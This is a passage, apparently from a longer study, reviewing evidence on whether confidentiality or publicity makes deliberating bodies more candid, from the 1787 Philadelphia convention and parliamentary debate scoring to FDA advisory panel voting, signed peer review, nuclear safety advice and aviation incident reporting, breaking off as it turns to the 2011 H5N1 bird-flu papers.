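The commissioners and trustees who say they hold back in public have seldom left a record of what they said in private. Some parliaments, however, keep records of closed sessions, which researchers can compare with open debates. Researchers can also check whether openness changes the budgets and bills that legislatures pass.

### Philadelphia and Paris

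The convention that drafted the US Constitution met behind closed doors in Philadelphia in 1787, and its rules forbade delegates to tell outsiders what anyone had said. Two years later, the French Constituent Assembly debated in front of crowded galleries. Spectators shouted at speakers, and lists of deputies who favoured a royal veto circulated in Paris.

The historian Katlyn Carter, interviewed for Democracy Paradox's *Does Democracy Die in Darkness?* (2023), says the Americans met behind closed doors to keep out public pressure, so that they could compromise and change their minds before presenting a finished text. They also believed that the common good would emerge from discussion among wise and virtuous men, so they saw less need to consult outside opinion.

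James Madison, a leading delegate, later gave the best-known defence of this secrecy. He said that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to stay consistent, whereas in secret they could drop an opinion once they stopped believing it. He thought a public convention would not have produced a constitution.

The source for this is weak. The historian Jared Sparks visited Madison in April 1830 and paraphrased his remarks in a journal. Madison was 79 and recalling events from 43 years earlier, and he had an interest in defending the convention.

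However, there is earlier evidence that delegates reasoned this way. Madison's notes for 28 May 1787 describe a proposal to let any member have the votes recorded by name. George Mason of Virginia objected that such a record of members' opinions "would be an obstacle to a change of them on conviction", and the convention dropped the idea. Madison revised his notes in later life, so they are not entirely independent of his later views. Together the two sources are good evidence of why delegates wanted secrecy, but they cannot show that a public convention would have failed.

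The political theorist Jon Elster compared the two assemblies in *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998). His analysis, developed further in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), separates *arguing*, in which speakers try to persuade one another with reasons, from *bargaining*, in which they rely on threats and promises. Bächtiger and Tschentscher summarise his findings, which also draw on the German assembly of 1848–49, in *Deliberative Demokratie zwischen Faktizität und Geltung* (2007). Discussion behind closed doors was more serious and respectful but involved more bargaining. In public, speakers had to justify their demands and appeal to the common good.

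In Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware threatened that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally. A few days later he said that the other delegates had misunderstood him. He could back down more easily because no newspaper had printed the threat. But secrecy had also made the threat easier to issue, and a threat may be a bluff, so blunt speech in a closed room is not always candid.

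The comparison cannot isolate the effect of publicity because the two assemblies differed in other ways. Philadelphia had 55 delegates, while the French assembly had well over a thousand deputies and met during a revolution. Deputies who feared the crowd had to worry about their safety as well as their reputations.

### Having to sound principled

Elster also gives one of the best arguments for publicity, the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers who want something for selfish reasons can seldom admit it in public, so they have to present it as a matter of principle. This can change what they ask for as well as how they ask.

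Suppose a delegate who owns a glassworks wants a tariff on foreign glass. In private, he might offer another delegate his vote in exchange for support. In public, he argues that young industries need protection from foreign competition. When a weaver later asks for the same protection, he has to support her or look dishonest. He also has to avoid a principle that fits his own business too neatly, because nobody would believe he was sincere. He may therefore propose a ten-year tariff, although he would prefer a permanent one.

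The delegate is less candid in public, where he never mentions his glassworks. But his colleagues hear an argument they can test, and the resulting tariff may be better for everyone else. As with *mimicking* at the FOMC, decisions may improve even though speakers become less candid.

The argument is strongest when a speaker hides a selfish motive. If the delegate instead hides a doubt about whether tariffs help young industries at all, his colleagues don't learn something they needed to know.

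In a 2004 article, *Behind Closed Doors*, the political theorist Simone Chambers argues that both secrecy and publicity can harm deliberation. Publicity is supposed to make people examine their own reasons more carefully, because they must explain themselves, and offer reasons that everyone could accept, because they are addressing everyone. In her view, secrecy mainly threatens the second benefit, since a closed group can argue intelligently from premises that only its own members hold, and nobody present will challenge them. Publicity can threaten careful reasoning, because a speaker facing a mass audience may flatter it or fall back on slogans that sound public-spirited.

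Chambers therefore emphasizes who sits on a closed committee. Varied members have to find reasons that people who disagree with them can accept, which partly makes up for the lack of an audience. Like-minded members would not face this pressure. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann similarly argues in *Secret Government* (2021) that legislators should deliberate in private, but only if the legislature selects the participants in a particular way and outsiders can hold them to account.

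### Scoring parliamentary debates

To test such claims on modern parliaments, researchers needed a measure of the quality of debate. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) developed one, the *Discourse Quality Index* (DQI), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*. The index is based on the ideas of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that norms are valid only if everyone affected could accept them after free and reasoned discussion.

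Coders divide a debate into speeches, counting each interruption as a separate speech. They score only the parts that make a demand, meaning a proposal about what the legislature should or should not do. Steenbergen and colleagues tested the index on a five-hour House of Commons debate in February 1998 about women's issues. Two of them independently coded the 56 speeches that made a demand.

| What coders score | Lowest score | Highest score | Agreement | Kappa |
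|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech short | Speaker can take part normally | 100% | – |
| Level of justification | No reason | At least two complete justifications | 73% | 0.62 |
| Content of justification | Interests of a group | Common good | 88–100% | 0.78–0.84 |
| Respect for groups | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark | 88% | 0.75 |
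| Respect for others' demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark | 89% | 0.84 |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignored | Acknowledged and valued | 89% | 0.56 |
| Constructive politics | Speaker sticks to a position | Compromise that fits the agenda | 100% | – |

*Kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

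The coders agreed on the level of justification 73% of the time, well above the 30% or so expected by chance. Their 89% agreement on counterarguments is less impressive because most speeches contained none to score, so chance would have produced about 76% agreement. Both coders found a counterargument to score in only five speeches.

The coders agreed on 461 of 504 judgements (91.5%), or 87% excluding the 168 judgements in categories where every speech received the same score. This level of agreement is good, but both coders had helped to invent the index, and outsiders might have agreed less often.

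One Conservative member suggested that parents could spend a childcare allowance on washing machines if they did not need receipts. She got 1 out of 3 for justification because she gave a reason but no argument that this would happen. A Labour member got the full 3 for giving three complete reasons to extend family-friendly employment policies to fathers.

### What the index leaves out

Habermas's theory also requires speakers to be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out because coders cannot observe what speakers really want. Bächtiger and Tschentscher add that private reservations should not count in principle, because a legislature makes legitimate decisions through what its members say and do. They may be right about legitimacy, but leaving out sincerity means that the DQI measures how people argue and not whether they are candid.

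If the committee member who suspects that the staff's forecast is too optimistic says, "I can't explain why, but this worries me", she makes no demand and coders ignore the remark. She gets the highest score for justification if she suppresses the doubt and gives two well-constructed arguments for the official policy. Coders also leave out clarifying questions, one of the most useful signs of exploratory discussion. The index therefore measures the decision stage better than the exploratory stage.

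Its measures of respect can also be misleading. In the 1998 debate, a Conservative raised a concern about pensions, and the minister, Harriet Harman, replied that this was "an important issue" which a review was discussing with actuaries. She may have meant it, but she conceded nothing, and she still received the highest score for respect towards a counterargument.

### Open and closed parliamentary debates

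The team then used the DQI to compare debates in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The main results appear in *Antecedents of deliberation*, by Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, a chapter of their 2004 book. Bächtiger and Tschentscher describe the analysis as covering 52 public and non-public debates, and report how closed sessions differed:

- Speakers justified their demands less fully.
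- They appealed less often to the common good.
- They showed more respect for other people's positions and counterarguments.
- They were no more likely to agree with a counterargument.
- They were no more likely to propose a compromise.

The first three differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. They match Elster's account of the constitutional assemblies fairly well, and the discipline effect would account for the fuller justification in public.

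The lack of any effect on agreement is harder to reconcile with Madison's defence of secrecy. If an audience stops politicians from admitting that an opponent is right, they should admit it more often in private. In these debates, politicians were more polite in closed session but did not concede more often. However, they may change their minds between meetings, which the scores for each speech would miss. They may also have little freedom to concede even in private, because their party has already decided how they should vote.

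Parliaments usually hold closed sessions in committee, so comparing open and closed debates also tends to mean comparing large groups with small ones. Committee members may know one another better and deal with a bill at an earlier stage, which could explain some of the extra respect they show. They may also justify demands briefly because their colleagues already know the background. Coders can count an unstated argument if its meaning is clear to everyone in the debate, but they may not recognise one that only specialists would follow.

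Bächtiger and Tschentscher call the differences between settings substantial but "rather subtle" (in German, *eher subtil*). The debates resembled the philosophers' ideal only when several favourable conditions came together, as when members of the Swiss upper house discussed an uncontroversial subject in private. The DQI has no agreed threshold for a good debate, so a statistically significant difference could separate two mediocre ones. Bächtiger and Lindell try to solve this problem in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* by using an exemplary debate as a standard.

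Better discussion did not clearly lead to fairer decisions. Bächtiger and Tschentscher describe Markus Spörndli's 2004 study of 20 debates in the German committee that settles disputes between the two houses of parliament. Debates that scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index more often ended in unanimous decisions, even after Spörndli allowed for how divided members were at the start. But the scores had almost no effect on how much the decisions helped the worst-off. That depended mainly on who held power in the committee. Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues (2005) report the same pattern in *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures*.

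### Open-meeting laws in American states

Politicians who oppose open meetings often say that such meetings make compromise impossible. Harden and Kirkland tested this claim on American state legislatures in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (2020). They recorded when each state adopted an open-meeting law that covered its legislature. Several legislatures later exempted themselves while leaving the law in force for city councils and school boards, so Harden and Kirkland could study the effect of closing meetings as well as opening them.

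They compared changes within each state over time with several measures of compromise and gridlock, such as whether the legislature passed its budget on time, how polarised it was, how often the parties worked together and how many bills it passed. They found almost no effect on any of these measures. The estimates were precise, so noisy data does not explain the result, and states showed little sign of reacting differently from one another.

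Legislators choose when to exempt themselves, which could bias the comparison. If they closed their meetings when negotiations were already getting harder, the comparison might hide the benefits of secrecy. In their supporting material, Harden and Kirkland partly address this problem by checking whether states were following parallel trends before the change and by using alternative statistical methods.

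*It's Transparent*, a smaller study that Weeks wrote as a master's thesis, suggests that averages could still hide differences. It looked at bills that members of both parties sponsored together between 2010 and 2016. Primary elections, in which parties choose their candidates, seemed to encourage or discourage this cooperation depending on whether committees met in public. General elections made no difference. A legislator who fears a challenger from her own party may have more reason to avoid being seen making concessions.

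Harden and Kirkland's result is strong evidence against the claim that openness causes gridlock. It says much less about candour, for several reasons.

If negotiations only moved elsewhere, none of these measures would change. For example, if two party leaders used to settle the budget in a committee room and now settle it in an office, the budget will still pass on time.

Compromise also requires little candour. Suppose one party wants to spend $10 million on a bridge and the other wants $20 million. They can settle on $15 million without anyone revealing that the engineers' estimate looks unreliable. A legislator who would have raised that doubt in private may stay silent in public, and the bill will count as a successful compromise either way. The measures also would not detect a drop in questioning like the one among the more exposed delegates in Vietnam.

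Finally, open-meeting laws may not have greatly changed what legislators could say in private. Many state constitutions already required open sessions of the full house, and members voted under their own names. Legislators' work was therefore quite public before these laws, whereas an expert panel might go from complete privacy to a live audience.

In their 2022 book, *The Illusion of Accountability*, Kirkland and Harden extend the analysis to other outcomes. They again find that open meetings do not change legislators' behaviour or give citizens more power to change it, but they link open legislatures to more organised interest groups. According to Notre Dame News' *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry*, surveys from 2012 to 2020 suggested that people in states with open meetings were more satisfied but knew less about their legislatures,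 and some were less likely to know which party controlled the lower house.

If so, lobbyists may be the people who follow open meetings most closely. A legislator who watches her words in committee might then be worrying about an industry group that funds campaigns, while most of her voters don't know the meeting took place.

### Negotiators and lobbyists in Europe

Ministers from EU member states negotiate laws in the Council of the European Union. Outsiders can follow some of these negotiations much more easily than others. In *Striking a pose* (2013), James Cross found that governments tended to take more extreme opening positions when outsiders could observe them, and concluded that transparency encourages grandstanding.

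More divisive subject matter in the open negotiations probably does not explain Cross's result. Officials are more likely to withhold Council records when a negotiation is controversial, which should make the open cases look less divisive than the secret ones.

An extreme opening position is often a misstatement, because the government would accept less than it demands. But governments also exaggerate in secret to get a better deal from one another. Cross's comparison suggests that an audience at home gives them another reason to exaggerate, as it does for the representatives in David Stasavage's model. Opening positions do not show how far governments later moved, so Cross's result is compatible with Harden and Kirkland's finding that openness changes final outcomes little.

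Lobbyists are a demanding test of Elster's argument about hypocrisy, since their job is to advance private interests. *Backstage behaviour?* (Naurin 2007) compared how business lobbyists behaved in more and less transparent settings in Sweden and the EU. In a book published the same year, Naurin analysed confidential letters from businesses to the European Commission. If publicity civilises politics, lobbyists should bargain for themselves in private and appeal to the public interest when others can read what they write.

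The results in *Backstage behaviour?* mostly supported the opposing theory, that transparency makes problems harder to solve and drives the sides further apart. Naurin added that the theory of deliberation was still needed to explain how lobbyists behaved in private. An official cannot easily defend a policy by saying that it would raise one company's profits, so even a confidential letter from a lobbyist has to give reasons that the official can use. The official may therefore have some of the civilising effect that Elster attributes to the public.

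These letters are weak evidence about candour, because a lobbyist writes on behalf of a client, and her letter will look the same whether or not she believes her argument.

### Settling interests and judging facts

Experts such as engineers are expected to revise their estimates when they see new data, but a legislator who abandons her position may be breaking a promise. Bächtiger and Tschentscher quote James Fishkin and Robert Luskin's observation that voters elect legislators to support or oppose certain things, and therefore do not expect discussion to change politicians' basic preferences, at least in the short term.

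The bridge budget could settle halfway between two demands because no figure was correct independently of what people wanted. But suppose two engineers put the chance that the bridge will fail at 1% and 10%, and the higher estimate comes from a test that only one of them has seen. Splitting the difference at 5.5% would be a mistake. The other engineer needs to know about the test, and might then conclude that 10% is right. If the first engineer conceals it, everyone could misjudge the risk, whereas concealing a bargaining position may only change the deal.

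Cross's finding about opening positions is therefore a poor guide to experts who have nothing to bargain over. Harden and Kirkland's null result is equally hard to apply to expert panels, because a panel can reach agreement on time and still miss a fault.

Mason's objection to recorded votes applies more easily to experts. He worried that people would find it hard to abandon a position they had taken on the record, and the Zurich students had this difficulty even when the only question was the colour of a jar. The effect of publicity on justification may also apply, since experts too can give fuller reasons when outsiders will read them.

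Whether people are judging facts or bargaining depends on the question as much as on their job. Politicians judge facts when they ask whether a tax will raise enough money, and experts bargain when their panel has to divide a research budget. Panel members who represent companies, patients or campaign groups may have to answer to them for the positions they take, much as legislators answer to voters.

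## Drug panels, peer reviewers, and nuclear and accident reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice when it finds a new medicine hard to assess. The experts meet in public and mostly judge facts, such as whether a drug works and how dangerous its side effects are. At a typical day-long meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their data, members of the public may speak, and the panel discusses the FDA's questions and votes on them. The FDA posts a verbatim transcript online. It makes the final decision but usually follows the panel's advice.

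In 2007 the FDA changed how these panels vote but not who could watch. Researchers can therefore use the change to study experts' influence on one another separately from the public's influence on them.

### Voting in turn and voting together

Until mid-2007, members voted aloud, one after another. When the chair of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx asked a Dr Katona to start, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question". Members have since voted simultaneously, at first mostly by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. After the vote, each member states their vote for the record and explains it.

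In its guidance on the new procedure, FDA (2008) said that early votes might sway later voters, and that a passionate audience might make this worse. It rejected secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion.

*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) notes that nobody seemed to have proposed secret ballots, even though critics constantly worried about drug companies' influence on panel members. It explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A secret ballot helps a doctor who fears that a company will stop hiring her if she votes against its drug, but it doesn't remove the bias of a doctor who owns shares in the company, because she gains from approval whether or not anyone knows how she voted. The FDA and its critics both saw the problem as the second kind. Secrecy would also have failed often, because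 nearly half of the votes were unanimous, which reveals how everyone voted.

### How many votes followed the herd

For *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) collected 10,466 drug panel votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% after they began voting simultaneously. The drop alone does not prove that members had been copying one another, because the later drugs may have been harder to judge.

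Newham and Midjord therefore built a model in which some members rely only on their own assessment and others also consider the votes already cast. Members voted in seating order, which was unrelated to their backgrounds, so the sequence of votes helps to show how many members were of each type. They estimate that about half of members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of votes cast in turn were *herd votes*, meaning votes that would have gone the other way if the member had not seen her colleagues' votes.

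On a panel of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question, enough to turn a 10–1 result into a unanimous one. A little herding can therefore greatly increase unanimity. In simulations where the panel began with no leaning either way, 25% of results were unanimous when members voted in turn and 9% when they voted at the same time. Voting at the same time also made the panel's overall assessment more accurate, especially when each member's own information was poor.

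About 55% of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members. The FDA often adds temporary members because they know about the product or disease in question, so voting in turn may have weakened the advice of these specialists. Similarly, newcomers to the FOMC changed more than veterans did after 1993.

A herd vote may still be candid, because the model assumes statistical herding, in which members sincerely learn from earlier votes. But the model would also count a member who kept her opinion and voted with the others to avoid standing out, so its results cannot be used to separate the two motives. Urfalino and Costa found at least one remark that suggests a wish not to stand out. At a 2003 meeting, a member said he thought everyone's answer should be no, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far".

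Members may also influence one another before anyone votes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined the non-unanimous votes of an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority. When members vote in turn, this is compatible with herding, because early voters help create the majority that a later dissenter opposes. But the same pattern appeared when members voted at the same time, so the order of speaking seems to matter as well.

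### What members could no longer say

Voting aloud had let members qualify their answers. Urfalino and Costa studied 38 votes from the two and a half years before the change and found many of what they call "yes, but" votes. In February 2005, a few months after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx from sale, a panel voted 17 to 15 that the drug's benefits and risks justified marketing it. Four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose. If the FDA had counted those four separately, the result would have been 13 in favour, 15 against and four in favour with conditions.

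These members were candid about their doubts, but the vote count left those doubts out. After the change, abstentions rose from 0.5% of individual votes to 4.1%. Urfalino and Costa suggest that some members who would previously have said "yes, but" abstained or voted no instead. Members can still explain their doubts after the vote, when they can no longer influence their colleagues' votes, properly or improperly.

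Urfalino and Costa argue that the FDA wanted members to share their reasons while reaching their own judgements. In the published version, *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), they call the new method "secret-public" voting because a vote is secret while members cast it and public immediately afterwards. Unanimity fell from 45% to 36% in their data, which included too few votes to rule out chance, but the larger studies found a clearer fall.

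### Broader discussion

The new procedure may also have changed what members said before voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. It argues that members can stay passive during the discussion if they expect to hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own, but when everyone votes at once, they have to find out beforehand what the others know.

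To measure the breadth of discussion, the researchers used software that places words with similar meanings close together in a 100-dimensional space, then calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread. After 2007, discussions became broader, members directed more of their questions to one another (9.9% of all questions, up from 8.0%), and they shared speaking time more equally. The researchers estimate that broader discussion explains slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity, which would mean that herding explains less of it than Newham and Midjord suggest.

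That estimate is uncertain, because a complicated drug could produce both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote. Every panel switched at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. The researchers did adjust for many differences between meetings, and they got similar results when they looked only at the three years before the change and the three years after it.

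They also report that panels gave better advice after the change. Among drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, companies later withdrew 8.6% of those from before the change and 3.4% of those from after it for safety or effectiveness reasons. This difference is based on eleven drugs and could easily be due to chance. The fall in new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety label, is much larger. Among drugs approved without one, the share that later needed one fell from 33% to 9%.

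However, in the same data, the FDA approved 39% of the earlier drugs and 53% of the later ones with a boxed warning. The panels may have become better at spotting risks, as the researchers believe. The FDA may also have become more willing to attach warnings at approval after the Vioxx scandal, which would leave fewer drugs needing one later.

### Colleagues and the public

Under both procedures, the public could attend the meetings and read the transcripts, and members voted under their own names. Less publicity therefore cannot explain the fall in unanimity. The fall shows that some of the panels' agreement had come from members influencing one another, and that a panel can reduce this influence without meeting in private.

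It also shows that experts will disagree openly in front of an audience, since most votes after 2007 were split, but nobody knows whether they would have disagreed more in private. The FDA's suggestion that an audience strengthens momentum remains untested, because there is no group of panels whose members voted in turn without an audience. The European Medicines Agency's equivalent committee meets in private, but national authorities nominate its members and it follows different procedures, so we would learn little about the effect of publicity from simply comparing it with the FDA's panels.

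### Reviewers who sign their names

Scientific journals have tested the effects of attribution more directly. The researchers who assess a paper before publication are traditionally anonymous to its authors. Reviewers who must sign their reviews have a reason to be cautious, because an author they criticise may later judge their own papers or grant applications.

In 1999 Susan van Rooyen and colleagues published a randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). They sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose which reviewer's name the authors would see. Editors rated the reviews on a scale from 1 to 5 and found no meaningful difference (3.09 for named reviewers and 3.06 for anonymous ones). Named and anonymous reviewers also made similar recommendations and took about the same time. But 35% of the people asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of those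 who could remain anonymous.

BMJ reviewers already signed their reports to authors by the time of van Rooyen and colleagues' second trial, published in 2010. In this trial, the researchers told some reviewers that the journal might also post their signed reports online. Quality again hardly changed, although these reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on each review. The researchers approached 1,039 reviewers, and 55% declined to take part. That figure has no comparison group, and some people may have objected to joining a study rather than to publicity.

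A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, published by Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues in 2000, found more of an effect. Signed reviews were better and more courteous, took longer to write, and were more likely to recommend publication. The trial included only reviewers who agreed to sign, and about a quarter of those approached had refused. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open publishing, describes the evidence on naming reviewers as neutral to positive for quality. One study it covers found that signed reviews were 15% longer at journals where signing was optional, but reviewers who choose to sign may be more thorough anyway.

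In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues combined the randomised trials and found that open review slightly improved the quality of reports and made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection.

Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues (2019) studied five Elsevier journals that began to publish reviewers' reports alongside accepted papers and let reviewers choose whether to sign. The data covered 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017. Bravo and colleagues found no significant effect on recommendations, on how long reviewers took or on their willingness to review. The share of invitations that reviewers accepted did fall, from about 44% to 31%, but they attribute this to a longer-term decline. Younger reviewers and those outside universities became more positive in their recommendations, and men wrote somewhat more constructive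 reports. Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named.

| Study | Change | Quality and tone | Recommendations | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999 | Authors learn the reviewer's name | No clear change in quality | No clear change | Refusals 35%, against 23% |
| Walsh and colleagues, 2000 | Authors learn the reviewer's name | Better and more courteous | More favourable | About a quarter would not sign |
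| van Rooyen and colleagues, 2010 | Journal may post signed reports online | No clear change in quality | Not a main outcome | 55% declined to take part |
| Bravo and colleagues, 2019 | Journal publishes reports, names optional | More constructive among men | No clear change overall | No clear change, but only 8.1% signed |

Reviewers seem to mind being named much more than having their reports published. But the Elsevier journals published reports only for papers they accepted, so the most sensitive reports, those that led to a rejection, stayed private.

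### Whether signed reviews are candid

The trials measured the quality of reviews, not their candor. The BMJ's editors scored reviews on criteria such as whether the reviewer discussed the paper's methods, gave constructive comments and supported them with evidence. As with the index of parliamentary debate described earlier, a reviewer could score higher by leaving out a suspicion she could not prove.

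The refusals matter for the same reason. If the people who decline to sign are the harshest critics, or junior researchers with the most to lose, signed reviews will look normal even though editors receive less criticism. The 1999 trial compares the reviews that editors received, so it cannot show what those who refused would have written. Reviewers may also move their doubts into confidential comments to the editor, which many journals allow.

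More favourable recommendations are hard to interpret too. Reviewers who sign may withhold valid objections, or they may stop making careless ones. To tell which, researchers could plant errors in a paper and compare how many are reported in signed and unsigned reviews. But *The present and future of peer review* points out that people who know they are in an experiment may not behave as they normally would.

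### Nuclear safety advice in public

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told it privately that the committee could not yet be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission allowed construction anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. After the resulting dispute, Congress made the committee permanent by law in 1957 and required the commission to make the committee's reports on licence applications public.

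The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power. It falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it holds most of its meetings in public, and it publishes transcripts. It sends its conclusions in a letter from the whole committee, and members who disagree can add comments under their own names. In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to cut the committee to the minimum the law requires and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on novel or noteworthy issues.

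The advisers in 1956 were candid in private, and the commission could overrule them quietly because outsiders did not know what they had said. The episode is therefore a good argument for publishing expert advice, but it provides little evidence about how publicity affects what experts are willing to say. No study seems to have compared the committee's discussions before and after 1957. Its members still question companies and NRC staff in public, so detailed technical criticism is at least possible in public.

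### Disagreement among the regulator's staff

The NRC also has formal procedures for employees who disagree with their managers. An engineer who objects to a document in preparation can refuse to approve it and explain why in writing, and the responsible managers must reply. If she objects to a position the agency has already adopted, she can file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel not involved in the original decision examines it, a senior manager decides the case, and she can appeal the decision. When the case closes, she can ask the NRC to publish the file.

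Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, filed such an opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could withstand the earthquakes that nearby faults might produce. The public learned of the confidential opinion in August 2014, when the Associated Press reported on it. The NRC rejected his appeal the following month and released the records.

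In 2016 seven NRC engineers, acting as private citizens, filed a public petition so that their warning about a weakness in nuclear plants' electrical systems would be heard.

Staff file only a few differing professional opinions a year. They may seldom disagree strongly with the agency, settle most disagreements informally, or be afraid to file. An internal NRC study in 2018 reported that some employees feared reprisals for raising concerns, and that some who had raised them believed their careers had suffered. A belief in retaliation is enough to keep people quiet, though these reports cannot show how often managers retaliated.

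Keeping a file from the public does little to protect an employee from her managers, who already know who wrote it. Publishing it might protect her better, because people would be more likely to notice if managers punished her. But an employee who expects automatic publication may worry about looking disloyal or helping the agency's opponents in a lawsuit. The NRC partly avoids this problem by letting her ask for publication once the case is over.

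### Promises to accident witnesses

After a serious crash, the US Air Force may run two investigations. One collects evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary cases, and its witnesses testify under oath. The other is meant only to prevent another accident. Its witnesses do not take an oath, and investigators can promise them that the Air Force will use what they say only for safety.

The military safety privilege lets the armed forces keep witnesses' confidential statements to accident investigators out of court. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court protected these statements and the investigators' deliberations, but did not give the same protection to mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage.

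The Supreme Court considered the privilege in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot was severely injured when he ejected from a fighter whose engine had failed, and he sued the companies that made his ejection equipment. The companies used the Freedom of Information Act to request confidential statements from the safety investigation. The Court ruled unanimously that the Air Force could refuse. It reasoned that companies should not be able to use the Act to get documents they could not normally get through a lawsuit.

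The Air Force relied on sworn statements from its officers to argue that witnesses would be less frank without the promise. The Court did not test this claim, and did not need to, because lower courts had recognised the privilege for two decades. The claim is plausible, particularly for a mechanic who would have to admit a mistake, but the case is evidence only that courts accept it.

### The Columbia inquiry

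The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 took a similar approach. It held more than 200 formal interviews and promised many interviewees confidentiality, but it also heard witnesses at public hearings. NASA put the board's civilian members on the federal payroll, which kept the board outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act and allowed it to deliberate in private. Some members of Congress objected that they could not freely use the interviews.

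The board's report is detailed and critical of NASA, so confidentiality did not prevent a frank result. It is harder to say whether confidentiality produced one, because some of the report's strongest evidence comes from documents. While the shuttle was still in orbit, the engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email protesting against managers' refusal to seek images of possible damage to its wing. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

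NASA's engineers held back because of people inside the organisation, as Arthur Schlesinger had in the discussions about Cuba. No members of the public were listening to the engineers during the flight.

### Reports of near misses

Civil aviation provides better evidence that protecting people makes them disclose more. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally does not impose a penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

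The founders chose NASA to receive the reports because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The system has since received more than a million reports, many about events investigators would otherwise never have heard of. But pilots also have a reason to report that is unrelated to secrecy, because reporting may save them from a penalty. It is also impossible to tell from the total how many reports NASA would have received under other rules.

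The before-and-after comparison is clearer in Denmark, which introduced a new law on reporting by aviation staff in 2001. According to a 2003 account by Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic control service, controllers there filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year. Reported cases of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

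An increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance or to Danish airspace suddenly becoming so much more dangerous. However, the law made several changes at once. It protected people from punishment if they reported, kept their reports confidential and exempted them from freedom of information requests, but it also made reporting compulsory. The comparison shows that these changes together increased reporting. Nobody knows how much confidentiality contributed, and it may have mattered less than the protection from punishment.

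### Witnesses and experts

An accident witness often knows something that nobody else does. If an air traffic controller misheard an altitude, investigators may never find out unless she admits it, and she could lose her job for doing so. A promise not to punish her removes her main reason to stay silent. Investigators can often check her account against recordings or wreckage, so they lose little by withholding her name from the public.

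Experts on a review panel usually judge evidence that their colleagues can also see. They risk their reputations more than their licences, so immunity from punishment doesn't remove their main worry. Outsiders also have more reason to want an expert's name and reasoning, because they need to assess her qualifications, financial interests and argument. The Danish figures therefore do not show that drug panels or reactor committees would be more candid in private.

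Some people both report facts and judge what they mean. A company engineer at a safety review may know that a test failed and think that the failure doesn't matter. Her employer could punish her for revealing the failure, and other experts could reasonably want to examine her judgement in public. Reviewers could take her account of the test in confidence, check it against the company's records, and publish the result without naming her. They could then ask her, or an expert with no ties to the company, to defend the judgement openly.

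## Whether the findings carry over to reviews of dangerous capabilities

None of the experiments and reforms described so far involved people deciding whether to publish a dangerous virus experiment or release a powerful AI system. Such decisions require judging a technology's *dangerous capabilities*, meaning abilities that could enable serious harm on a large scale. The public records of these reviews show what reviewers concluded and the terms they worked under, but seldom what they believed beforehand. The records therefore can't be used to measure candour, but they help to show which of the earlier findings are likely to apply.

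### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review two unpublished papers. The papers described how to change the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spreads between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led one study and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led the other.

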